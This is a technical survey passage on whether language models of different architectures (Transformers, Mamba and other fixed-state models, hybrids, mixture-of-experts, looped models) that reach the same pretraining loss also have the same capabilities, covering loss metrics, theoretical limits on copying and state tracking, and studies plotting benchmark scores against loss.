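# Does Equal Pretraining Loss Mean Equal Capabilities Across Model Architectures?

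## What pretraining loss measures and which architectures are compared

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting text, usually measured on text that the developers kept out of the training data. A lower loss means better prediction. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which developers train the model on a very large body of existing writing. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the next small piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give the piece that actually follows a higher probability.

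Loss is popular because it is cheap and regular. One pass over a sample of text yields it, with no exam questions and no graders, and it falls smoothly as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common formula for that fall:

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of training data, and $\epsilon$ is the loss that remains however large $p$ and $d$ become. Researchers fit the constants to small training runs and use the fitted formula to predict the loss of larger ones.

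People want a low loss because they want models that answer questions, write programs and work through problems. Scores on such tasks change much less regularly with scale than loss does. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Many researchers therefore predict capabilities in two steps, first predicting the loss from the training budget and then the capabilities from the loss.

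The second step assumes that a given loss means the same thing in every model. That is doubtful when the models differ in architecture, which here means the form of the computation a model performs, as distinct from its size, data, optimizer and later training. Lourie and colleagues use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the optimistic view that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. Whether this view is correct now matters in practice, because large models depart from the standard design and some proposals for limiting AI development would use loss as their measure.

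### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A model does not read letters or words directly. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(t_n \mid t_{<n})$$

where $p(t_n \mid t_{<n})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat; dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, one to which it gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, and one to which it gave one in a thousand adds 6.9.

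Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over $k$ tokens has a perplexity of $k$, which is why people often read perplexity as a count of equally likely candidates.

Bits per byte divides by the length of the text itself instead of the number of tokens. In the usual encoding an English letter or a space takes one byte. With $B$ bytes in the text, the conversion in *Byte Language Models* (2026) is

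$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The text "The cat sat down" is 16 bytes long. Suppose a tokenizer splits it into four tokens, one for each word, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The losses on the four tokens are 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to 10 bits, and the whole sentence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Now suppose a second tokenizer splits the last word into "do" and "wn". A second model gives these pieces probabilities of 5/8 and 4/5, and gives the first three words the same probabilities as the first model. Since 5/8 times 4/5 is 1/2, both models give the sentence the same probability.

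| Measure | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost (bits) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| Perplexity | 5.66 | 4.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The second model looks better by loss or perplexity, although the two make the same prediction, because it divides the same total by five instead of four. Bits per byte is the same for both models because both divide by 16. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) bases its conversion between units on the same observation, that the information in a text does not depend on how one segments it. One can also divide by the number of words, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes both options as independent of the tokenizer.

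Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that converting loss to bits per byte does not fully remove the tokenizer's effect. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 11.8 for one of 128,000. Converting to bits per byte multiplies this loss by the number of tokens per byte, which shrinks as the vocabulary grows, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The tokenizer affects the score even before training because common tokenizers build their vocabularies from data and turn frequent strings into single tokens, so an even spread over tokens already favors ordinary text.

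Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution of text scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Untrained models spread probability evenly over their vocabularies, and even spreads over two different vocabularies are generally different predictions about text. A metric that depends only on predictions and distinguishes any two of them therefore can't give these models the same score. Bits per byte lacks the third property but has the other two, which makes it a reasonable choice for comparing which model encodes a text in fewer bits.

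Bits per byte is less useful for comparing what the models can do. The same paper examines 85 versions of a 24-layer network, which another researcher had trained with different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. If lower bits per byte reliably went with higher scores, the correlation between the two would be close to −1. On four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming, it ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. Some of this weakness is probably noise, since the scores varied across tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs. A clearer cause is that, on a multiple-choice question, bits per byte depends partly on how strongly the model expects the response to be one of the listed options, whereas accuracy depends only on which option it prefers. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from how strongly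 the models expected a listed option.

### What has to match

Two models have matched loss when they reach the same loss on the same held-out text, measured with the same tokenizer or converted to bits per byte. Using the same tokenizer is better, and *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of prediction on 546 kinds of English text and code, recommends it.

Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so two models that tie on one sample may not tie on another. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it in subject. These correspond to losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats. They warn that such collections can differ in how the files were processed as well as in the writing. They also recommend removing from the training data any passage that appears in the test text, since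 a model can predict a memorized passage well without being good at prediction in general.

The measured loss also depends on how much earlier text is available at each prediction. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting the test text into separate blocks of that length gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the blocks by half, so that nearly every token has at least 512 tokens before it, gives 16.44 for the same model and text. The difference of 0.17 nats comes entirely from the measuring procedure. This matters particularly when comparing architectures, because they differ in how they handle distant text, and models that match on short passages may not match on long ones.

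Pretraining data is easier to overlook, since it does not appear in the formula. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted models' losses on one dataset against the same models' losses on other datasets and on test questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted these loss-to-loss curves substantially, and changing the tokenizer shifted them moderately. So two models with the same loss on the same web pages can have quite different losses on science questions because one of them trained on more science. If a study varies architecture and data together, researchers cannot tell which of them produced a difference in capability.

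A smaller problem arises when models are compared at different stages of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, toward the end of training, and the loss falls as they do. Magnusson and colleagues therefore advise comparing unfinished models only when they have completed the same fraction of their training runs.

### The architectures

The architectures differ most in where they store earlier text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states formally that earlier text can influence a prediction only through whatever store the model can access at that moment.

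**Full attention** is the mechanism of the Transformer, the standard design. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The model caches the keys and values of every token separately, so it can single out a word from many pages back. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta, 2026) puts the cache of a one-billion-parameter Transformer at 256 MiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. A variant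 called sliding-window attention reduces memory and computation by keeping only the most recent tokens.

**Fixed-state models** compress everything they have read into a memory of constant size. In a state-space model, the memory $h_t$ after token $t$ follows from the previous memory and the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t + Dx_t$$

where $y_t$ is the output of the layer. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, some of these coefficients depend on the input, which allows the model to hold on to one token and let another fade. Linear-attention models arrive at a similar update from the other side: they drop the softmax, so that they can add the contributions of all earlier tokens into a single matrix. The memory of a Mamba model in the Meta comparison took 13.4 MiB, about 5% of the Transformer's cache, and it would take no more for a text a hundred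 times as long. The Transformer also needed about 18% more computation per training sample. Mamba is not cheaper in every respect, since each of its blocks had 2.5 times as many parameters. And new material has to share a fixed space with the old.

**Hybrid models** mix full-attention layers with fixed-state or sliding-window layers. Most alternate the two kinds through the depth of the network, while others run both side by side within a layer. Only the full-attention part keeps a cache that grows with the text, so the designer can control memory use by choosing the ratio. Bae and colleagues tested ratios from one attention block per Mamba block to one per twelve, and note that earlier designs tended toward one in eight. Kimi (2026), the model arm of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced a large hybrid called Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to its model card, it has 69 linear-attention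 layers and 24 full-attention layers, so only about a quarter of its layers keep a growing cache.

**Mixture-of-experts models** change the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own and sit between the layers that look back at earlier text. They replace a feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This doesn't change how the model stores earlier text. It reduces computation because most parameters aren't used for any given token, but the machine must still hold all of them in memory. Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token. For these designs, "two models of the same size" is ambiguous because size could mean either total or active parameters.

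**Looped models** run the same layers several times over. Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *One Model to Loop Them All*, divide a network into input layers, a block that repeats, and output layers, so that with $k$ loops a token passes through

$$D(k) = L_{\text{in}} + k\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{out}}$$

layers. Their models, built at Nvidia, have 14, 24 and 14 layers in the three parts. One loop means 52 layers of computation and four loops mean 124, with the same stored parameters. The attention layers inside the block produce new keys and values on every pass, and *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) puts the price plainly: cache memory and the time to produce each token both grow linearly with the number of loops. Sharing one cache between loops can avoid the extra memory. Ladhak and colleagues keep only the last loop's entries and retain most of the benefit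 of looping. In a four-loop model, however, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that sharing worked only while the model was writing its answer. Sharing while it read the prompt cost more than 10 points on a test of school mathematics.

### Three versions of the claim

"Equal loss means equal capability" can mean at least three things, and someone could accept one of them and reject the others.

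The mildest version of the claim concerns zero-shot scores, which measure performance on questions given without worked examples or a long document to consult. These scores depend mostly on what the model stored in its parameters during pretraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues test this version with a loss based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, given the question. This loss can improve without any gain in accuracy, because the correct answer can become more probable while a wrong one remains more probable still.

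A stronger version covers what a model can do with its prompt. This includes finding a detail in a long document, reasoning over material the prompt supplies, and in-context learning. In-context learning means doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. All these abilities depend directly on how the model stores earlier text, which is where full attention and a fixed state differ. For example, two models could know the same facts about the world, but only one might be able to repeat a telephone number from the third page of a contract.

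The last version concerns results after further training. Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. They first fine-tune it on examples and apply reinforcement learning, which are together called post-training. The results then also depend on how readily the model changes, which the loss does not measure directly. This question arises even within one architecture. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a pretraining setting that pulls parameters toward zero, and tests whether the pretraining loss predicts how they perform after later training.

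The evidence differs for each kind of capability. Fits across many trained models bear mainly on zero-shot scores. For prompt-based abilities, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that give different architectures the same constructed task. Claims about further training are harder to test cleanly, because researchers have to take every model through the same later stages, and a recipe tuned for one architecture may not suit another.

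## What equal average loss can and cannot guarantee in theory

Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model has some loss. After "She ordered a cup of", several words would be reasonable, and the best a model can do is to give each of them its true probability. The average loss of a model that always does this is the entropy of the text, $H$. To see how much worse another model is, let $P$ be the true distribution of the next token after a context $c$, and let $Q$ be the model's prediction. Writing $-\ln Q$ as $-\ln P + \ln(P/Q)$ and averaging the two parts separately gives

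$$L(Q) = H + \mathbb{E}_c\left[\sum_t P(t \mid c)\,\ln\frac{P(t \mid c)}{Q(t \mid c)}\right]$$

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the prediction from the truth. It is zero where the two agree exactly and positive everywhere else. Two models with matched loss therefore have the same average divergence, $e$, but they may differ from the truth in different places. For example, one might be poor at arithmetic and the other at names.

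### Equal averages and rare skills

Take some kind of context that makes up a fraction $p$ of the text, such as the places where a passage is about to repeat a name from an earlier page. Let $e_k$ be a model's average divergence in those contexts. Divergence elsewhere can't be negative, so $p\,e_k$ is at most $e$, and

$$e_k \le \frac{e}{p}$$

One model may reach this limit while another with the same loss has no excess loss in these contexts. Suppose $e$ is 0.1 nats and the contexts make up 1% of the text. The limit is then 10 nats. If only one token is correct, a model at that limit gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1 nats, or a probability of about 90%, $e$ would have to be 0.001. So equal loss guarantees little about a rare skill unless both models are extremely close to perfect prediction. Nobody can measure how close they are, because that requires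 knowing the true probabilities.

The guarantee becomes strong as $e$ approaches zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two models with excess $e$ give to any set of next tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{2e}$ on average. This limit is very loose for an excess of 0.1 nats, at 0.45, but falls to 0.045 for an excess of 0.001. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) derives a similar guarantee for text classification tasks that can be solved with a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities. To judge a film review, for example, one can append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words like "good" and "boring". A model whose loss is within $e$ of the minimum can solve such tasks with an error of order $\sqrt{e}$. The proof assumes nothing about the model's internal structure, so it holds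 for any architecture.

This agreement covers only text like the training text. As Saunshi and colleagues note, minimizing the loss determines a model's predictions only for contexts that can occur in that text. If a kind of prompt never occurs there, $p$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can have a very small KL divergence between them and still have dissimilar internal representations. Fine-tuning starts from those representations, so even models with nearly identical loss may respond differently to further training.

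### A copying example

Suppose a model could predict 5% of the tokens in a text by copying them from earlier in the text. Model A is good at this, and model B is poor at it but slightly better at predicting the other tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copyable tokens (5% of text) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Loss on other tokens (95% of text) | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| Average loss | 2.2825 | 2.2825 |
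| Probability of one correct copy | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Probability of ten correct copies in a row | 0.61 | 0.00005 |

Model B's advantage of only 0.05 nats on other tokens makes up for its large deficit on copying because there are 19 times as many other tokens. Model A's loss of 0.05 nats on each copied token corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.05}$, or 0.95, so its probability of copying ten tokens in a row correctly is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. Model B loses 1 nat on each copied token, so its probability is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. On a task that requires copying a ten-token serial number, model A would often succeed and model B would almost always fail.

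The figures in the last row depend on every copyable token having the average loss and on the models choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If model B had a loss of 10 nats on a random tenth of the copyable tokens and zero on the rest, its average would still be 1.00, but it would copy ten tokens in a row about 35% of the time. If it instead gave every correct token a probability of 0.37 and always output its most probable token, it would copy perfectly as long as no wrong token had a higher probability. So even the average loss on copyable tokens doesn't determine how well a model copies.

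The same problem arises for any long answer, since small errors accumulate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this through the share of good answers to which a model gives less than $1/N$ of their true probability. If this share is small, someone who samples about $N$ answers and can recognize a good one will usually find one. The share is at most

$$\frac{\text{KL divergence over the whole answer}}{\ln N - 1}$$

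but the numerator generally grows with the length of the answer. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 20 nats, and getting the share below 10% would take an $N$ of about $10^{87}$. In a graph-reasoning task, the real models did far better than this. Their divergence grew with length, while the share of badly underweighted answers did not. On the other hand, that share sometimes rose during training even as the divergence fell, so the better predictor was the worse source of answers.

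A model may not even need a long memory to reach a low average loss. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) considers predictors that can use only the last $\ell$ tokens. If the past and future of a sequence share $I$ nats of information, the best such predictor has an average loss at most $I/\ell$ above that of the best predictor that sees the whole past. With 100 nats of shared information and a window of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.1 nats per token. When the short-memory predictor does badly because it lacks distant text, the next token carries information about that text and enters the window, which limits the total extra loss from such errors to $I$. Learning this predictor could take an amount of data exponential in $\ell$, so the result does not provide a practical training method. But Sharan and colleagues take it as a warning that average error is a poor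 measure of progress on language, where long-range connections matter.

### What a fixed state cannot hold

None of these results depends on the architecture. Other theorems identify the tasks on which a particular architecture must fall short, and copying is the clearest case for fixed-state models. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider any model whose memory can be in one of $|S|$ states and whose output depends only on the current state. The model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ tokens and then has to repeat it. Everything it writes follows from its state at the end of the string, so it can write at most $|S|$ different things. There are $D^L$ possible strings, and it can therefore copy at most $|S|$ of them correctly:

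$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model with fewer than $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits of memory fails more than half the time, however many parameters it has and however much it computes at each step.

A Transformer avoids the problem because its cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies a string by finding where the last $n$ tokens it wrote occur in the original and writing the token that follows them. This works unless some run of $n$ tokens appears twice in the original. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ tokens, the chance of that is below $L^2D^{-n}$, so a modest increase in $n$ allows a much longer string.

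*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) extends the memory limit to tasks with a one-token answer, including associative recall. In the argument, one person runs a fixed-state model over a long list and sends only its final state to a second person, who then chooses which item to ask about. The model could answer every such question correctly only if that state contained the whole list. The memory needed for perfect retrieval therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

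Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning, doesn't help because that reasoning also comes from the state. The same limit applies to some tasks that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins each pair of points. Suppose each of many points is attached to one of two hubs, and the last line of the prompt adds a link between two of the points. The graph is a tree only if those two points belong to different hubs, so the model has to remember the hub of every point. Adding a single attention layer at the end of the network removes the limit, which is a theoretical argument for hybrid models.

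The theorem alone can't explain why Mamba models do poorly in some tests on short texts. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of only 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the 13.4 MiB state of the Mamba model in the Meta comparison could store about 7 million. Yet Wen and colleagues cite tests in which Mamba models with about 7 billion parameters were much worse than comparable Transformers at looking up numbers in a phone book of about 1,000 tokens.

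More recent work suggests that how models learn to use their memory also matters. The proof by Wen and colleagues assumes that the question comes after the text. If the question comes first, the model has to remember only one entry, but Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found that Mamba models still did badly on long phone books. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model. They traced the failure to the gates that control what each layer writes to memory. Without the marker, the layers that mattered most processed the entry before the network had identified it as relevant.

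*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) reports an even sharper case, in which one design retrieved items from a list of four pairs only 2.1% of the time, about chance, when distractors followed the list. The same architecture reached 100% with a training schedule that varied the distance between list and question. The networks were tiny and the schedule didn't work on every run, but the result shows that a fixed-state model can fail at retrieval even when the list fits easily in its memory.

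### What Transformers cannot track

Transformers have a different weakness in state-tracking problems, where each instruction changes a situation and the answer depends on the order of the instructions. An example is working out where ball 5 ends up, given five balls in a row and a long list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5". A person could solve this by keeping the current arrangement in mind. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) argues that neither Transformers nor the common state-space models can solve it for arbitrarily long lists, even though the state in a state-space model might seem suited to the task.

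The argument comes from circuit complexity. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and earlier work showed that a circuit of fixed depth can simulate it. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The five-ball problem is among the hardest in another class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, in which case no Transformer can solve the five-ball problem for inputs of every length.

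To extend this to state-space models, Merrill and colleagues write out the memory after token $i$ as a sum over all earlier tokens:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\right)\bar{B}_j x_j$$

Fixed-depth circuits can compute long sums, and they can also compute the product of the matrices $\bar{A}_k$ in both Mamba and its predecessor S4. In S4, every $\bar{A}_k$ is the same matrix, so the product is a power of that matrix. In Mamba, the matrices are diagonal, so computing the product only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Intuitively, we might expect a limit here because diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas the order of swaps matters.

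Besides the condition about the two classes, the theorem requires that the number of layers is fixed, that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and that the model answers at once. Chain of thought changes the result by letting Transformers imitate any step-by-step procedure that takes a reasonable number of steps. Wen and colleagues prove that a Transformer with chain of thought can reproduce whatever a small fixed-state model does, with a modest increase in size. The reverse isn't true, because the fixed-state model's memory is limited.

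Fixed-state models can also escape the theorem through a change in the update. Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, partly erases what it stored under a key before writing a new value there. Its memory matrix follows

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value, $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the model erases and writes. If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, the matrix in parentheses can be a reflection, and a suitable reflection swaps two stored items. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that such a model can solve every state-tracking problem with a finite number of situations. In theory, then, a fixed-state model of this kind is better than a Transformer at immediate state tracking and worse at retrieval, and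 a hybrid could be good at both.

In the same paper's experiments, models with 275 million parameters trained directly on state tracking mostly behaved as the theory predicts. The hardest tasks mixed swaps of variables with assignments of new values. The Transformers did not fully learn these tasks even at the training lengths of up to 256 steps. Gated DeltaNet models learned them at those lengths, and the versions that allowed reflections kept working on sequences up to about ten times as long.

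### Confident errors and equal perplexity

An average can also hide errors within a single architecture. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Transformer can be wrong on a long input while its log-perplexity on that input is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), which applies to Transformers whose position signals stay within a bounded range, as they do in most current models. In these models, changing a small enough fraction of a prompt's tokens, but not the last one, shifts the next-token probabilities only slightly, however long the prompt is. Roughly, this is because attention averages over tokens, so one token among many has little weight.

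Suppose that a Transformer copies strings of zeros and ones, and that it copies every prefix of some infinite string correctly and with complete certainty. If we flip one of the first $N$ digits and $N$ is large, the model's probabilities hardly change, so it outputs the original string and gets the flipped digit wrong. The other $N-1$ digits have almost no loss, and the loss on the wrong digit is large but finite if the software keeps probabilities from reaching zero. If that loss is 14 nats and the string has 10,000 digits, the error adds 0.0014 nats to the average. As $N$ grows, the log-perplexity goes to zero even though the copy is wrong every time.

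This result is compatible with the proof that Transformers can copy, because Jelassi and colleagues allow a larger Transformer for longer strings, whereas here the model is fixed and only the string grows. Veličković and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in a small Transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. But the theorem concerns one model and specially chosen inputs, so it implies nothing about whether two architectures with equal loss differ on ordinary text.

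Their other argument bears more directly on comparisons. They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its preferred answer the same probability, $c$. If the model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its log-perplexity is

$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Many combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same value, and together they form a curve of equal perplexity. The following models all have a log-perplexity of 0.551:

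| Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 90% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 92% |

The first model is underconfident, and the last three are overconfident. The model with 75% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, yet it is right least often. Differences in confidence complicate any attempt to rank models by loss, though they are less fundamental than an inability to copy, because developers can rescale a model's confidence after training without changing which answer it ranks highest.

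Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of digits contained an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, the correlation between loss and performance was −0.94, so copies with lower loss tended to perform better. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. Equal loss on familiar text is therefore better evidence of equal performance on familiar tasks than on longer or less familiar ones.

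### Possible and actual differences

These theorems describe what a model could do with suitable parameters, or could not do with any parameters, but not which parameters training will find. When two architectures train on the same text, learning to copy lowers the loss for both, and they may end up with similar errors as well as similar average losses. The $e/p$ bound limits how much they can differ, but no theorem predicts how much less than that real models differ.

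Details that seem minor can also change the conclusions. An earlier proof showed that fixed-state models without reflections could not tell odd from even counts, assuming exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs such a model that can, by using rounding errors. Trained Gated DeltaNet models without reflections also succeeded on tasks that earlier theory had seemed to rule out for them.

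Evidence from general-purpose models is mixed. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, Mamba models were worse at copying than similar-sized Transformers despite having lower perplexity, which is consistent with the memory theorem. The theoretical advantage of hybrids in state tracking is less evident. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares the 7-billion-parameter pretrained Transformer Olmo 3 with a pretrained hybrid version of the same size that allows reflections. Both performed at chance on the hardest tasks at every length, although the hybrid's architecture can in principle solve them. It is still unknown how often ordinary text and code require this kind of tracking, and how much of the gap between architectures it accounts for.

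## Studies that plot task performance against loss

The best evidence that equal loss means equal capability comes from studies that plot many trained models' scores on a task against their loss and check whether the points fall on a single curve. If two kinds of model share a curve, knowing which kind a model is barely improves a prediction of its score from its loss. These studies first compared models of different sizes, then models from different developers, and only recently different architectures with everything else held fixed.

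### Models of different sizes

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared six sizes of OPT, a family of Transformers from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. Meta had saved checkpoints, or copies of each model at different points in training, so the study could compare a large model early in training with a small one that reached the same perplexity much later. It tested the models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection, with two worked examples in each prompt.

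When Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against training compute or the number of training tokens. Models with the same perplexity also tended to predict individual tokens similarly, though not everywhere. The researchers generated text to which small models assign higher probability than large ones do, by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the smallest model. The text was grammatical but odd, with openings like "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". Perplexity on this text followed overall perplexity less closely, so models with the same overall perplexity still differed somewhat in their predictions.

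Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, repeated the exercise with their own models. They trained Transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, then 28 smaller ones from scratch on different amounts of text. The 12 tests, in English and Chinese, covered factual knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, exam questions and school mathematics. Models of different sizes again fell on the same curves of score against loss. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994.

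On four of the tests, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then scores began to rise. All-or-nothing scoring might produce such jumps by hiding gradual progress, so Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct choice. They found the same threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. But if such thresholds are common, two models compared near one need very closely matched losses, because a small difference could separate a model that has begun to solve a task from one that is still guessing.

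Neither study can settle the question about architecture. Xia and colleagues expected the relationship might be less clear for other architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models. Du and colleagues checked their result against published curves for two other families of Transformers, but they say they did not consider mixture-of-experts models or non-Transformers.

### Models from different developers

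*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models that differed in size, data, tokenizer and, in a few cases, architecture. The title refers to compression because any model that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a file-compression method, can use the model's probabilities to store a text in a number of bits almost equal to the model's total loss on it, so a lower loss means a smaller file. The paper measured loss in bits per character, which is like bits per byte but divides by the number of characters.

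The researchers chose text to match each ability, using recent web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning, with roughly 100 million characters of each. Across 12 benchmarks, the correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The relationship was much weaker when the text did not suit the benchmark, for example when they used code to predict general knowledge.

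Two of the models had clearly different architectures. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, and Jamba is a hybrid of Mamba layers, attention layers and experts. Both fell close to the line in programming, and Huang and colleagues took this to show that the result does not depend on architecture. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two models. Typical errors were 3.1 points, so a single hybrid could score three points above or below what its loss implies and still appear to fit. The comparison also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, both when measuring loss and when testing. This was a sensible way to treat the models equally, since all the benchmarks have short prompts, but it excluded the long contexts where a hybrid and a full-attention model would be most likely to differ.

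A high correlation over a wide range of models can also hide differences between similar ones. A correlation of −0.93 with errors of 3.1 points means that the scores predicted by the line have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the predicted scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same errors would shrink the correlation to about −0.54. The line is therefore good at separating weak models from strong ones but much worse at ranking models with nearly the same loss, which are the only models that the question about matched loss concerns.

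DeepSeek's coding models were an exception to the fit, scoring consistently above the line, perhaps because they had trained on material similar to the tests. Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit after finding signs that those models had seen some of the benchmark questions. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) dispute that the relationship is a straight line. They first gave each model a short training phase to make the models comparable, and found a logarithmic relationship between bits per character and programming ability. This difference matters for extrapolation but not much for comparing architectures, because models of different architectures could share a curve of either shape.

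### Loss-to-loss curves and the shifted power law

The study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is the most informative of these about architecture because they changed one factor at a time, whereas almost everything varies at once in a collection of public models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models they trained themselves and the rest from public models. The largest models they trained were a Llama-style Transformer with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 420 million. The public models included Transformers with up to 20 billion parameters and Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion.

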